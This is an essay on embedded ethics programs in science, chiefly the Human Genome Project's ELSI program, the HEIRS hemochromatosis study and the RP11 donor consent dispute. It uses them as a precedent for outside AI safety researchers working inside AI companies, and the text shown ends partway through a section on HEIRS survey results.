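# Embedded Ethics Programs in Science as a Precedent for AI Safety Residents

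## Embedded ethics programs and AI safety residents: the terms and the question

Embedded ethics programs pay ethicists and social scientists to study a scientific project from inside it. The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to map and sequence human DNA, started the first large one after its American director promised money for ethics in 1988. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology programs later adopted the idea. More recently, a few AI companies have let outside safety researchers work inside them for weeks at a time. In all these arrangements, the critic depends on the organization being examined for a salary, access to its work or a desk in the building. What can a critic in that position change?

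The genome program gave this kind of research its usual name, ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. The program also provided a way to fund such research through a set-aside, a fixed share of a science budget reserved for ethics research. In *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, Greenbaum (2026) calls the program an institutional experiment in building reflection on genomics into the science itself. Greenbaum also notes that the field has since spread far beyond the United States and beyond its early questions about privacy and genetic discrimination.

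### Critics, hosts and residents

An *embedded critic* works inside a research organization to examine its work and point out ethical, social or safety problems. For example, between 2000 and 2006 the US National Institutes of Health funded a $30 million study of screening for hereditary hemochromatosis, a disorder that overloads the body with iron. The study team included researchers in ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), who acted as mild embedded critics by surveying patients about matters such as stigma and discrimination. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) dates the "embedded ELSI" model from this study. Under that model, ELSI researchers form one component of a larger scientific project instead of holding separate grants.

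The *host* is the laboratory, research program or company where the critic works. In the hemochromatosis case, it was the consortium of research sites that ran the study.

An *AI safety resident* is an outside researcher who works on safety inside an AI developer for a limited period, with access that the public lacks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a clear example, in which a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) spent three weeks embedded in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Members of the company's own safety staff would not count because they are not outsiders. Evaluators who test a company's models from their own offices are harder to classify, since they may see a good deal of confidential material without working inside the company.

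A salary is the most obvious form of dependence on a company, but researchers can also depend on it for access to its models. METR, a research organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, acknowledges that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. The sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, warns social scientists who build their methods on a company's models that the company can revoke access or price it beyond their reach. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims, though only ones it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

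### Three ways of joining ethics to science

Karabin and colleagues distinguish three usual arrangements. In separately funded research, an ethicist wins her own grant, picks her own question and publishes findings that the scientists may never read. In the consultant model, scientists ask an ethicist for advice, so she tends to hear only about problems they have already recognized. In the embedded model, she joins the research team. She can hear about decisions before the team makes them, but the team's plan may also determine which questions she can ask.

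Embedding has become more common over the past two decades, partly because funders have asked for it. A 2003 US law, for instance, required the national nanotechnology program to integrate research on societal and ethical concerns with its technical research. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) describes the change as a move from research *on* science to research *with* science. It also identifies two different motives behind the change. Some advocates want to make scientists more reflective about their work, even if this disrupts it, while others want to help research teams reach their existing goals. The difference matters for AI safety residents because a person hired to help a team reach its goals has little reason to ask whether those goals are good.

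AI safety residents fit this scheme imperfectly. They are embedded by location, but a red-teamer behaves more like an inspector than a collaborator. A red-teamer also needs much the same training as the engineers whose safeguards she attacks, whereas an ethicist in a genomics study examines the consequences of other people's technical work.

### Co-optation and marginalization

Embedded critics can fail in two ways. *Co-optation* happens when the critic's presence serves the host's reputation or goals but the critic can no longer oppose them. *Marginalization* happens when the critic can still object but nobody with power over the work has to listen.

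Worries about co-optation date from the start of the genome program. Karabin and colleagues report that some bioethicists expected the ELSI program to act as a "shield" against public criticism, while some genome scientists feared it would police them. Eric Juengst, the ELSI program's first director, later gave the bioethicists' view some support. *Unbounding ELSI* (Adsit-Morris, Collins and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he wrote, after leaving the post, that the program's primary goal had been to support genomics, not to critique it. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that housing ELSI research within the genome project ruled out truly independent critique, and that the program did too little to steer the science upstream.

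An invented example may help distinguish co-optation from marginalization. A laboratory is developing a fast-growing alga for fuel and plans to test it in open ponds. Ruth, the sociologist on the team, suspects that the alga could escape and choke a nearby lake. Her contract is up for renewal, and she has grown fond of her colleagues. She is co-opted if she ends up calling the risk "manageable" in a report that the laboratory then puts on its website. She is marginalized if she writes exactly what she thinks and the director thanks her but starts the trial as planned, because she has kept her independence without making the lake any safer.

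If Ruth has been co-opted, she needs a salary from someone other than the director and the right to publish without his consent. Giving her a vote on the trial would not help, because she would vote yes. If she is being ignored, she needs a rule that holds up the trial until somebody has answered her memo. An independent grant would not make the director read what she writes.

Real proposals differ in the same way. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* recommends a remedy for co-optation: funders of research on deliberate climate intervention should reserve five percent of the total budget for independent ELSI research. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) addresses marginalization. In its hypothetical scenario, the US National Science Foundation requires each institution it funds to set up a committee with at least two faculty members, an ethicist or policy expert and two representatives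 of communities that the research may affect. The committee must review supported research on autonomous systems before anyone publishes it, licenses it or takes it to a commercial partner, and the institution keeps public records of the decisions. A duty to review has force only if the reviewers can refuse approval, and the proposal's subtitle accordingly mentions veto power.

Dependence does not guarantee co-optation. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, one of the companies it relies on for access, and stated publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A co-opted reviewer would be unlikely to do this. METR could still be marginalized, since a company can read a critical review and change nothing.

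### Five levels of influence

The word "influence" is too broad to be useful on its own. A critic may change what researchers are aware of, their daily work, what they choose to study, whether a project goes ahead, or what the public knows. Each kind of change requires different evidence, as the example of Ruth's laboratory can again illustrate.

| Level | What Ruth might change | What would count as evidence |
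|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The biologists start to think about the lake | Interviews before and after her stay, in which they raise the risk unprompted |
| Practice | Technicians switch to a strain that dies outdoors | Dated protocols and notebooks that differ before and after |
| Agenda | The team begins to study survival in lake water | A new item in a grant application, with staff and money behind it |
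| Decision to proceed | The director postpones the trial, cancels it or attaches conditions | Minutes that record her objection, and a delay or condition that really held |
| Public knowledge | The town learns that escape is possible | A published finding that outsiders could not have obtained for themselves |

Fisher and colleagues write that successful integration "demonstrably changes technical practice". This is a sensible standard for a collaborator, and it excludes cases where everyone calls the conversations stimulating but carries on as planned. It is incomplete as a standard for a critic. A safer strain makes the pond trial easier to defend, so Ruth could meet the standard without anyone raising the larger question of whether to grow the strain outdoors at all.

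Reaching one level also doesn't require reaching those below it. An outside evaluator may tell the public a great deal without changing anything within the company. Karabin and colleagues credit the hemochromatosis researchers with informing clinical and public health guidelines, but conclude that these researchers could not effectively challenge whether the study itself, or genetic screening in general, should proceed.

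### Why influence is hard to prove

Even a documented change may have had other causes. After the hemochromatosis study, expert bodies advised against screening the general population. They cited social concerns such as insurability, which fell within the ELSI researchers' field, but they also cited inconclusive evidence about the health benefits and risks, which might have been enough on its own. A workshop cosponsored by the genome institute's ELSI program had already called population screening premature in 1997, before the study began. Ethics research probably did matter here, but it is hard to know how much of the credit belongs to the *embedded* researchers, because the study can't be rerun without them.

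Larger claims about what these programs achieved are harder to show. In the podcast interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson grants that ELSI did not stop the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, but she argues that years of anticipatory debate allowed the international community to condemn his work almost at once. Her argument is plausible, but I doubt anyone could show that it is true.

 

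Scientists might have objected just as quickly without three decades of ELSI grants, and there is no way to check. The genome program's founders called ELSI funding an experiment, with an "ELSI hypothesis" that science funding should include money for ethics and social research. According to Karabin and colleagues, they began without having settled how to measure the outcome.

The people who report on these programs also have a stake in how they are judged. A host that has paid for a critic would like to report that it listened, and the critic would like to report that her work was worthwhile, particularly if she needs another grant or invitation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, describes the organization's own risk report as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, which may well be right but is a self-assessment.

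Asking the researchers themselves does not solve this problem. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR gave little weight to a survey about use of the company's model, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Scientists' reports that a resident ethicist changed their thinking deserve similar caution. Dated documents and comparisons with similar teams that had no critic are better evidence. The most persuasive evidence is a change that the host had resisted and that required it to give something up.

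### The genome precedent in AI

These questions are now pressing in AI because developers use their strongest models internally before outsiders can study them. For an exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with METR their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. A researcher who waits for the public release sees none of that monitoring and may be studying a model that the company's staff have already used for some time.

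In 2025 Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, proposed an ELSI for AI in the journal *Science*. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* summarizes the proposal as a call for ethics research integrated with the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence gathering. Nelson told Green that she wants the argument about values to happen before companies deploy a system and something goes wrong. She gives the example of chatbots. Developers may have checked that they give fairly reliable outputs, but people went on to use them for therapy and companionship. Nelson thinks a broader inquiry would have anticipated such uses, though she does not claim that it would have prevented every harm.

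The blog post that summarizes her proposal also offers a friendly reply. It lists three obstacles that were smaller in genomics: private companies control the technology, they develop it fast, and many of the decisions that matter are expressed mathematically. A social scientist can observe a genetics laboratory, ask questions and explain to lay people what she saw, but choices about what an AI system should optimize are much harder to observe or to put into ordinary words.

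The mathematics looks like the easiest of the three problems to address, since a technically trained resident can read work that a visiting sociologist cannot. Private control is harder. A public funder can write an ethics component into the terms of a grant, as the National Institutes of Health did for hemochromatosis. Only legislation could impose the same requirement on a company that pays for its own research, and Nelson does not expect such legislation in the United States. She appeals to companies' interest in their brands and in public trust, so each company still decides whether to admit a critic.

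## The Human Genome Project's ethics program, 1988 to 1997

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, promised money for ethics research in the autumn of 1988, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) put him in charge of its part of the Human Genome Project. Like the AI companies that now admit outside researchers, he had no legal duty to do so, though many people have since assumed that Congress required the money to be set aside. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, recalls that Watson made the promise in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference, and that the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH was as surprised as the scientists were. The NIH decided to stand by him.

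### Watson's motives

Watson could expect political trouble, and Karabin and colleagues trace his caution to the 1970s, when biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Leading researchers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and drew up safety rules for their own work. The activist group Science for the People objected that this was like asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarette production. Watson took part in the meeting, but he feared that irrational public worries would bring unjust restrictions on research, and in 1979 he blamed the whole affair on "misguided egalitarianism".

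By 1988 the genome project faced similar suspicion, and the history of eugenics made it worse. Two official planning studies had warned of discrimination and commercial exploitation. At a congressional hearing that Watson attended, the bioethicist Thomas Murray urged Congress, federal agencies and private foundations to support research on the ethical problems. According to Juengst, however, Watson was the first to propose that the genome project itself should pay for this research.

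People who knew Watson disagreed about why he set up the program. The most damaging story, which implies that he designed it to fail if he meant what he said, comes from Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the program's working group. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats her report that Watson said at a genetics policy meeting that he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", led by the former child star Shirley Temple Black.

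Watson's conduct suggests otherwise. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant who assessed the program in an Institute of Medicine volume, reports that Watson strongly wanted the group to include Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist skeptical of the genome project. He later pressed the group to go beyond discussion and seek money for pilot studies. He also defended the spending before hostile colleagues. At a 1990 briefing, a senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidize "self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the cat was out of the bag, since the public was already worried. "Why put the cat on TV?" the official asked. The remark that Andrews reported may have been a joke, or Watson may have been telling scientists what they wanted to hear.

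He could also have been both sincere and self-interested. At the 1988 press conference, he complained that people were "afraid of genetic knowledge instead of seeing it as an opportunity". If good policy protected people from genetic discrimination, they would have less reason to fear the science. Juengst, who ran the program from 1990 to 1994, accepts that this rationale took the value of genome research for granted. The program could examine how to do the research responsibly, but not whether the public should spend its money on something else. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, agreed that the project was the wrong funder for an independent study of how much priority it deserved.

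### The money and the two parts of the program

Watson first offered up to 3 percent of the budget. Karabin and colleagues give the project's first-year budget as $27.9 million, so the full 3 percent would have been $837,000. That was a large sum for bioethics, though small for a large biology project. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) reports that the NIH program had a budget of $1.57 million by fiscal 1990.

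The Department of Energy, the other US sponsor of the genome project, needed more persuasion. In 1989 Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would show whether the department was serious. Watson warned the department that Congress would "chop your head off" if it did not pay for ethics. The department then committed 3 percent of its own genome research money. The NIH share rose to 5 percent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress passed a statute requiring "not less than 5 percent."

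Estimates of the early spending differ. The journalist Leslie Roberts wrote in *Science* in 1993 that the program had spent $20 million in four years, while Juengst puts the total at over $10 million by 1993 and almost $20 million by 1994. For comparison, he notes that the genome researcher Eric Lander received about $10 million in 1993 alone.

Most of the money went to a grant program. Scholars proposed their own projects, outside reviewers judged them, and those who won grants published what they found. The NIH invited work on nine topics, from insurance and privacy to the history of eugenics. By September 1991 it had funded 25 grants and ten conferences.

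The second part was a working group of seven people, which first met in 1989 under Nancy Wexler, a psychologist who studied Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Its members, who had expertise in genetics, law and ethics, were supposed to anticipate the consequences of mapping the genome, encourage public discussion and "develop policy options". In its literature, the genome center spoke of ensuring equal access to counseling, controlling the quality of genetic tests and setting rules for the clinicians who used them. Hanna called these "awesome goals for an entire government".

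The group began without research staff, and its members, apart from Wexler, were technical consultants who served at the pleasure of the genome center's director. Juengst notes that under federal advisory committee law each meeting technically created a new group, so the group did not exist between meetings.

These arrangements help explain why the grant program lasted and the working group did not. The 1993 statute reserved money for "reviewing and funding proposals", which meant grants. According to Dolan and colleagues, the two agencies paid for the working group's activities from their administrative budgets. A director who disliked the working group could therefore fund fewer meetings, but could do little about a grantee's book, because peer reviewers had approved the project and the statute protected the budget. Juengst knew of only one serious political intrusion into the grants, when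 the NIH canceled a conference that reviewers had approved. The decision caused a national controversy, and the NIH reinstated the grant.

The two parts also faced different expectations. A historian with a grant had done her job once she finished a good book. The working group was expected to produce policy but had no power to enact it.

### Cystic fibrosis screening

The program's clearest early success concerned cystic fibrosis, a serious disease that children develop only if they inherit an altered copy of the same gene from each parent. People with one altered copy are healthy carriers, but two carriers can have an affected child. After researchers identified the gene in 1989, laboratories could test healthy adults, and doctors had to decide whether to offer the test to everyone.

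Carrier screening was an awkward subject because people would use the results mainly to make decisions about having children, which raised the politics of abortion. The first tests also missed about 30 percent of carriers. Other NIH institutes declined to fund studies of screening.

In September 1990 the working group invited 12 experts to a workshop and then asked the genome center to lead pilot research. The center called for proposals in April 1991 and later that year awarded $1 million to clinical teams at eight institutions. The teams studied how well people understood the test and its results, and how clinics could protect them from psychological harm, stigma and discrimination. The American Society of Human Genetics urged caution about carrier testing until the studies were complete.

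Hanna thought the results would come too late to matter. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had published its own report on carrier screening in August 1992. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and detected 90 to 95 percent of carriers, and much of the debate had died down.

Hanna was too pessimistic. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, report that the studies were the basis for an NIH consensus conference in 1997, and that two medical societies then based practice guidelines on its recommendations. Boyer and McEwen helped direct the ELSI program, so they have an interest in its reputation, but the guidelines are public documents from outside bodies. Hanna did credit the studies with setting a useful precedent by assessing a genetic test's psychological and social effects as well as its accuracy and safety. The National Cancer Institute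 later did the same for a marker of inherited cancer risk.

The cystic fibrosis work changed medical practice, but it did not challenge the genome project, because it dealt with what clinics should do with a gene after scientists had found it.

### The conflict under Francis Collins

Watson resigned in 1992 amid a dispute over gene patents, and the physician and geneticist Francis Collins took over in 1993. The ELSI program was already under attack. A House committee had concluded in 1992 that the program had no process for turning research into policy recommendations, and some genome scientists complained that the working group had lost touch with their science. The group's insurance task force had proposed basic health coverage for all Americans, whatever their medical history. One scientist said that if the group wanted to change health care, it should "let Hillary pay for it", referring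 to Hillary Clinton, who was then leading the White House effort on health reform.

Collins at first gave the group more resources. He had worked on inherited breast cancer and worried that finding the gene would expose thousands of women to discrimination, so he wanted practical results. In December 1993 he argued that the group should become a proper policymaking body. He paid for two professional staff positions from the budget for his own new laboratories. The group also added clinicians, genome scientists and representatives of the public.

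Relations then broke down. Most of what follows comes from later accounts by two members of the group, Andrews and Beckwith, but Karabin and colleagues also draw on press reports and interviews.

Collins and his staff added a genome scientist to the group without a nomination or vote by its members. Andrews later accused Collins of having "begun to stack" it. Collins and his staff also limited the group's budget and number of meetings. Andrews recalled one funding round in which all but one of the research projects concerned two genes that Collins's group was studying.

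The sharpest disagreement was over race and behavior. In 1994 *The Bell Curve* claimed that there were racial differences in IQ scores, and sensational news stories about genes and behavior followed. The working group wanted to quickly publish a statement on the book's errors and to fund research on the social implications of behavioral genetics. Collins and his staff delayed the statement. They also vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics, arguing that the Human Genome Project had nothing to do with race or behavioral genetics.

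Collins was right in the narrow sense that the project was sequencing DNA, not studying intelligence. But the ELSI program existed to consider how people might misuse genetics. Its call for proposals included the history of eugenics, and Watson had introduced his ethics plans in 1988 by recalling what happened in Germany before the war. A host that can rule such a subject out of scope can avoid debating it.

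Andrews, who had become chair in 1995, resigned in February 1996. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced her temporarily, asked for the group to become independent of the genome center. He also called the division of money between science and ethics absurd and raised the idea of a 50:50 split.

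On April 30, 1996, Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, appointed a committee to evaluate the program. It reported in December. According to Karabin and colleagues, the evaluation supported Andrews's concern about autonomy but proposed splitting up the group's functions. The committee thought the mandate was too broad for any single body. It recommended one committee to coordinate grants and plan research, and another, in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to work on public policy. It also wanted better coordination of research ethics within the NIH.

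The remaining members of the working group resigned in anticipation of the change. In July 1997 the agencies established the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, which reviewed grants and helped set research priorities but did not take over the working group's policy role. A federal advisory committee on genetic testing followed in 1998.

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of the evaluation: Collins may have used it to remove a group whose agenda he disliked, or it may have moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it. Boyer and McEwen call the evaluation part of "a routine five-year planning process", but its timing, less than three months after Andrews resigned, suggests that it was not only routine. People outside the dispute, including the House committee, had also said for years that the group was poorly placed to make policy, so both readings could be true.

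### Hanna's criticisms and Juengst's reply

Critics' main complaints were that the program shielded the genome project from public criticism, that its researchers could not be independent, and that its work had no channel for influencing policy. Juengst published his answer the same year the working group fell apart.

The program's existence gave the project some protection from criticism, since Watson and his successors could tell Congress that somebody was looking into the ethics. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, refused to apply for grants to keep its views independent. Juengst replied that peer review made grantees about as independent of government influence as publicly funded researchers could be. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked that he had never seen another federal science program "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst could name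 grantees who had studied the project itself. Stephen Hilgartner examined how it set priorities, and Dorothy Nelkin critiqued the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote it.

These examples are good evidence that the money did not silence people. They are weaker evidence that grantees influenced the genome project, because a scholar can publish a sharply critical book about the project without changing it. Juengst suggested that grantees could in principle "derail" the project by persuading Congress to stop funding it, but nothing like that happened.

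His better example was the Human Genome Diversity Project, a proposal to collect DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in March 1993, William Schneider, a historian with ELSI funding, correctly predicted an angry political reaction. The NIH and the Department of Energy withheld support until the organizers had built better relations with the people they wanted to study. Ethical objections helped delay the project, but it was a new proposal from population geneticists, so the agencies did not have to give up anything they had already started.

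Hanna made the fullest case that the program lacked a route into policy. She called it a possible "missed opportunity". Most of its products were academic articles that few policymakers would read, and nobody had the job of pulling them together. The working group had no representatives of insurers, employers or consumers, although it had taken on insurance as a major subject. The group also had no authority. When a congressman asked in 1991 how an ELSI recommendation might become law, the NIH director described a process that ran through the health department and the White House budget office.

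Juengst thought this view was mistaken about how ideas reach policymakers. He called the program an "un-commission", a community of scholars and professionals who follow a subject for years and take their findings to whichever body can use them. He argued that official commissions come and go and are "captive to the political process", while grantees can keep working, say what they like, and take up questions that nobody thought to put in a commission's mandate.

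He could point to some recent failures. Congress had set up a bioethics committee in 1985, for example, but its congressional overseers fought over abortion and it closed without issuing a report. But Hanna could cite a commission that had worked. In 1982 a presidential commission distinguished gene therapy that affects only the patient from changes that the patient's children would inherit. The distinction calmed the debate, and the next year an NIH committee agreed to oversee the field, as the commission had proposed.

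Juengst's favorite success grew out of an issue that was not on the program's agenda. Researchers often study large families to find disease genes, and the existing rules on human subjects did not cover many of the problems that arise, such as whether a researcher may ask a woman to recruit her cousins, or whether a journal should print a family tree that neighbors might recognize. Scientists and patients raised such questions at a conference in February 1991, and a second meeting the next year showed that research groups had contradictory practices. By 1993, the genome center and the NIH office that protects research subjects had added a chapter to the guidebook that the office sent to every institutional review board, the local committee that approves research on people. An alliance of patient groups turned the same points into questions that families could ask researchers.

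In this case, ethics research changed the guidance geneticists received on how to treat the people they studied, largely through the informal contacts that Juengst described. But the guidance reached every review board because a federal office had the authority to issue it.

Juengst had also warned that turning the working group into a commission would be "a mistake", because the group would then have to compete at something it was badly equipped to do. The group's collapse supports both his view and Hanna's, since a policy body without its own authority proved easy to remove.

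### Genetic discrimination and the 2008 law

Some of the program's influence took years to appear. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, to protect workers from genetic discrimination under the new Americans with Disabilities Act. Hanna reported that the commission adopted none of the group's recommendations in its final regulations. But by April 1995, after years of negotiation involving ELSI grantees, the commission had agreed that the act covered genetic testing before employment.

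Supporters most often cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which prohibits employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information. Dolan and colleagues list it among the results of ELSI research. Benowitz writes that the research helped lead to the act, and Boyer and McEwen call early work on discrimination a "foundation" for it. Mikami, in *From reading to writing genomes* (2025), describes the act as a leading example of what ELSI discussion produced.

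These accounts mostly assert the connection without showing how it came about. Some also come from interested parties. Benowitz worked for the genome institute, and Dolan's research center depends on the institute's funding. Still, the program funded legal and ethical work on genetic discrimination from its first years, when few others were paying for such research. A coalition of patient organizations and public interest lobbyists succeeded the program's insurance task force and took the issue to Congress. In 1996 a federal health insurance law stopped insurers from treating a genetic prediction as a preexisting condition when the person had no disease. It is reasonable to credit ELSI research with defining the problem and helping to keep attention on it.

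The program deserves less credit for the form of the law. In 1993, the insurance task force had argued that policymakers should stop distinguishing between genetic and other health information. It wanted to prevent insurers from using any information about a person's past, present or future health to deny coverage. The Clinton administration put the task force's recommendations into a health reform bill, which failed. In 2008, Congress passed a much narrower law that specifically protected genetic information.

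The influence of ELSI research on policy is easier to trace in gene patenting. Dolan and colleagues report that ELSI findings informed a federal genetics advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that the company Myriad Genetics lost. That committee succeeded one set up in 1998, after the working group had ended. Scholars did the research, as Juengst recommended, but it reached the court through the kind of official policy body that Hanna had found missing.

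These results also bear on the founders' "ELSI hypothesis". In Juengst's version, paying for ethics research alongside the science will help produce well-informed policy. The guidelines on cystic fibrosis and family studies support that claim reasonably well. Dolan and colleagues state a stronger version, in which a set-aside within the project was the *best* way to produce informed policy. Nobody has tested the stronger version, because no second genome project gave the same money to an independent commission.

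### The donor known as RP11

The program spent much more effort on the uses of genetic knowledge than on the conduct of the genome project. Hanna found only one grant directly related to the project's effects on science itself, a $100,000 award in 1992 to study links between universities and industry. The working group also did not address commercial conflicts of interest, partly because members assumed other staff were dealing with them.

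Scientists in the project read the genome from DNA "libraries", made by cutting a donor's DNA into fragments and copying them in bacteria. In the spring of 1996, project leaders learned that researchers had made several libraries without informed consent or ethical review. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), an investigation based on more than 100 internal documents, found signs that one library came from the body of a 19-year-old, which the family had donated to science without specifically agreeing to this use.

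Boyer and McEwen report that people in the ELSI community had raised concerns about relying on a single person's DNA, and that the program's expertise contributed to new guidance on donors in 1996. They call this the program's first direct contribution to the daily work of genome researchers, about six years after it began. Under the new plan, the project would recruit new donors, hide their identities from the scientists, and assemble the published genome from several people's DNA so that none would be easy to identify.

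Pieter de Jong's laboratory at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, recruited 20 volunteers in the spring of 1997. In the consent form, the researchers told them that they expected to take no more than 10 percent of the final sequence from any one donor. De Jong's team made its first new library from the blood of one of the ten male volunteers, identified in the records as RP11. The library was excellent, and by September 1998 the project's leaders were planning to draw between 60 and 90 percent of the sequence from a single donor.

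In an email to colleagues that month, Collins wrote that he felt uneasy about the consent form. The word "expect" did not strictly rule out a larger share, he noted, "but how far can we push this?" Because of the anonymity rules, nobody could tell which of the ten men was RP11, so the researchers would have had to ask all ten for fresh consent and hope that none refused.

In October Collins joined a conference call with the chair of Roswell Park's institutional review board. According to another participant's notes, he said that keeping to 10 percent would devastate the project's momentum. Days later the board voted unanimously against trying to find the men. It reasoned that the form had stated an expectation, not a guarantee, that a search might expose RP11's identity, and that delaying the genome would be unethical because so many patients stood to benefit. When the project published its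 draft in 2001, RP11 accounted for about 74 percent of it.

Collins told Undark that he had put no pressure on the board and that the decision did not place anyone at significant risk. He and Eric Green, who led the institute at the time of the interview, said combining many people's DNA would have caused technical errors. But Patrinos said "We were panicking," and Robert Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centers, said the larger problem was time, because the company Celera had announced that it would finish a human genome first.

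Several ethicists and lawyers whom Undark consulted rejected the board's reasoning. Hank Greely of Stanford University said the 10 percent figure was a substantial part of what the form promised about confidentiality, and he thought someone should at least have checked whether the men were in the phone book. Paul Appelbaum of Columbia University objected to the idea that "expect" left the researchers free to do otherwise. He also found it odd that the head of a funding agency had spoken directly to the board's chair. Many of the experts doubted that RP11 had suffered any concrete harm, but Appelbaum thought breaking promises in consent forms could damage trust in research generally.

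Undark's account of the decision names no ELSI adviser. The working group had disbanded, and its replacement dealt with grants and research plans. The working group might not have changed the outcome even if it had survived, because it had paid little attention to the project's own conduct. The 1996 guidance also made the problem harder to fix, because the anonymity that protected donors kept the project from recontacting RP11 alone. Misha Angrist of Duke University, in Undark's *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research*, criticizes the guidance for treating donors' knowledge of their own genomes mainly as a danger.

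The public genome had come to rely on one man's DNA without his agreement. Boyer and McEwen still present this history as a success, writing that the 1996 precautions looked especially wise when a commercial genome was criticized for relying on the DNA of one well-known scientist.

Another clause in the original consent form made donors give up any claim to profits from research on their blood. In July 1997, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services objected that federal rules forbade consent forms from waiving people's legal rights. By August the clause was gone, though RP11 had probably signed the old version already. Unlike the officials, Maynard Olson had no binding regulation to cite, only his own opinion, when he protested about the 10 percent promise in November 1998. Olson, who led one of the sequencing laboratories, wrote to Collins that he was "deeply distressed"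 to hear the director of a major genome center argue that the form "did not really mean what it said". By then the review board had already voted, and project leaders have never tried to tell the Buffalo donors about the change.

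## Ethics researchers inside genomic medicine studies

When the genome program's ELSI working group disbanded in 1997, ethics researchers kept their grants but lost their only body meant to make policy. Over the next two decades, many of them joined clinical studies that sought to apply the genome project's findings to medicine. They gained a place on the research team but often had to work on questions others had already chosen.

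People in the ELSI program also wanted closer contact with scientists. Dolan and colleagues report that in 2000 the group that took over the grant planning recommended more collaboration, partly because some scientists remained "indifferent or even hostile" to ELSI research. In 2003 another advisory committee suggested that ELSI researchers produce knowledge and the genome institute's policy office translate it.

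The institute also had to show that the genome project had been worth its cost. Karabin and colleagues, who interviewed people involved in the program, connect this pressure to the move into clinical research. Doctors running large studies had a use for colleagues who could study how patients reacted to genetic results or help recruit patients from groups that earlier studies had neglected.

### The HEIRS study

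The model took shape in the Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening (HEIRS) study. Hemochromatosis causes iron to build up in the body, which can damage the liver and heart over many years, but doctors can treat it cheaply by drawing blood at intervals. In 1996 researchers identified a gene, HFE, whose variants appear in most patients of European descent, so a DNA test might find people at risk before they fell ill. One of Karabin's interviewees recalled that genome scientists held the disorder up as a "poster child" for genomics in medicine because it had an easy remedy and seemed to raise few ethical problems.

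But many people with the hemochromatosis variants never become ill, and a healthy person who tests positive might still have trouble getting insurance. In March 1997 the National Human Genome Research Institute's ELSI program and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a workshop on the new test. According to the institute's page *Hereditary Hemochromatosis*, the participants concluded that testing the general population's DNA had no advantage over measuring iron in the blood and "introduces unnecessary risk". The workshop's research recommendations helped shape the call for proposals for HEIRS, according to Karabin and colleagues, so ELSI specialists influenced the study before any of them worked in it.

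In December 1998, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) issued a call titled *Iron Overload and Hereditary Hemochromatosis Study*. The institute asked for a study of 100,000 adults in primary care and set out much of the ethics work in advance. The researchers would ask whether patients found genetic testing acceptable, how they understood their results, how the results affected their families, and whether they had experienced stigma or discrimination. The institute also assigned these questions to stages, with a survey at recruitment, a longer assessment around the clinical exam, and a later follow-up. An ELSI researcher who wanted to study another question in the third year would have needed a separate substudy.

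The officials encouraged applicants to propose side projects on the policy implications of screening for a poorly understood disease, which they wrote were "of interest, but may be beyond the scope of the main study". Applicants therefore had to conduct the surveys but could choose whether to study policy. The NIH further constrained the research by funding HEIRS through contracts, in which the agency specifies what it wants to buy.

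The HEIRS Study's protocol, *Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study* (2001), gave the chair of the ELSI subcommittee a seat on the steering committee with the heads of the participating centers. The steering committee was responsible for developing the protocol and dealing with problems as they came up. Specialists in ethics, law and anthropology also joined the planning meetings, which began in February 2000. By then the NIH had awarded the contracts, so the committee could discuss how to run the study but not whether to run it.

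### What the surveys found

*Genetic screening for iron overload* found no evidence of discrimination. Researchers contacted 1,154 people a year after their clinical exams and asked whether they had had trouble with jobs or with health, life or disability insurance related to iron overload. They telephoned those who reported problems to learn what had happened. For comparison, they surveyed a sample of 939 participants whose screening results had been inconclusive.

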